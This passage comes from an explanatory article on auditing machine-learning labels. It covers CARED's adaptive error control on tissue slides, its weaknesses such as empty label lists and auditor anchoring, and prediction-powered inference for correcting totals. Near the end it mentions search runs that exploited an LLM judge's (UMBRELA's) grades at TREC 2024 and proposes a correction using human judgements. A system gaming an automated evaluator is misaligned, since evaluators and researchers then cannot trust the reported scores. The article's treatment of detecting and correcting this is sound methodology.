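The sum covers the audited cells of that type, and miss equals 1 if the correct type was not on the cell's list and 0 otherwise. If the target is 10%, experts audit 20 T cells, and four of their lists omit "T cell", the sum is 20 × 0.10 − 4 = −2. The level then falls, which lowers the cut-off for "T cell", so the next lists will include that type more often and fewer cells will skip review. If none of the lists omit it, the level rises and more cells may skip review.

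The researchers tested CARED on slides of pancreas, lung and ovary tissue with more than 300,000 cells in total. CARED let up to 70% of the lung cells skip review, and the cumulative rate of wrong automatic labels stayed below the 10% target. In the pancreas, the model was poor at recognising endocrine cells, which made up 2% of the total, and almost none of them skipped review. For comparison, the team ran 200 trials in which they set the cut-offs only once, from ten random batches of pancreas cells. The final error rates in these trials varied widely around 10%, whereas CARED's stayed close to it.

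During the tests on these three slides, the software revealed reference labels from measurements of gene activity, which are independent of how the cells look, and no pathologist reviewed the slides. In a smaller test, the cells arrived in the order a person had annotated them. Error rates again stayed near the target, although only about 137 cells were audited.

CARED's guarantee applies in the long run and covers all the unaudited cells, not only those that skip review. Out of every 100 cells, experts audit ten, and up to nine of the other 90 can get a wrong automatic label. If 70 cells skip review, as many as 13% of the accepted labels can be wrong. The separate levels protect rare types better than one overall limit, but they adjust slowly because audits include few examples of those types. If a season brings 40 photos of martens, a 10% audit will contain about four of them.

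The wildlife project would also need to change how CARED handles empty lists. When a cell's scores fall below every cut-off, its list is empty, but CARED still gives it the highest-scoring type and lets it skip review. A raccoon dog, which is not on the model's list of species, could be labelled "badger" this way, so the group should send photos with empty lists to people for review.

CARED's demonstration interface shows auditors the model's label and asks them to correct it if it is wrong, so anchoring would affect the audit. If auditors accepted half of the wrong labels, CARED would keep the recorded error rate near 10% while the true rate could be close to 20%. The three main tests avoided this problem by using reference labels, but a working system would have to hide the model's label until the auditor had answered.

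### When only the total matters

Sometimes the group doesn't need a correct label on every photo. To report the share of photos that show deer, it can keep all the model's labels and use an audit sample to correct the total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

estimate = average of the model's labels for all photos + average of (human label − model label) in the audit sample,

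where a label is 1 for deer and 0 for anything else. Suppose the model labels 45% of the 10,000 photos "deer". In an audit of 500 photos, it calls 20 other animals deer and misses five deer, so the correction is (5 − 20) ÷ 500, or −3 percentage points. The corrected share is 42%, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points.

The 500 human labels alone would give a margin of about 4.3 points, and the group would need about 2,500 to reach 1.9. Combining human and model labels is more precise because the human labels are used only to estimate the model's net error, which varies less from photo to photo than the presence of deer does. If the model were much worse, that advantage would disappear. The method also doesn't correct the wrong labels, so the group shouldn't treat the collection as corrected when it trains the next model.

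The same correction could help with the dispute over search evaluation. In 2024, TREC had UMBRELA's grades for all 301 queries and independent human grades for 27 of them. For each run, researchers could take the average UMBRELA score over all the queries and add the average difference (human score minus UMBRELA score) on those 27. A run that had exploited UMBRELA's grades would show a large gap and lose most of its unfair advantage. With only 27 queries the correction would be imprecise, so separating runs with similar scores would need more human judgements. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) also recommends combining a small set of human ratings with a model's, but warns that researchers may stop collecting human ratings as language models do more of the judging.
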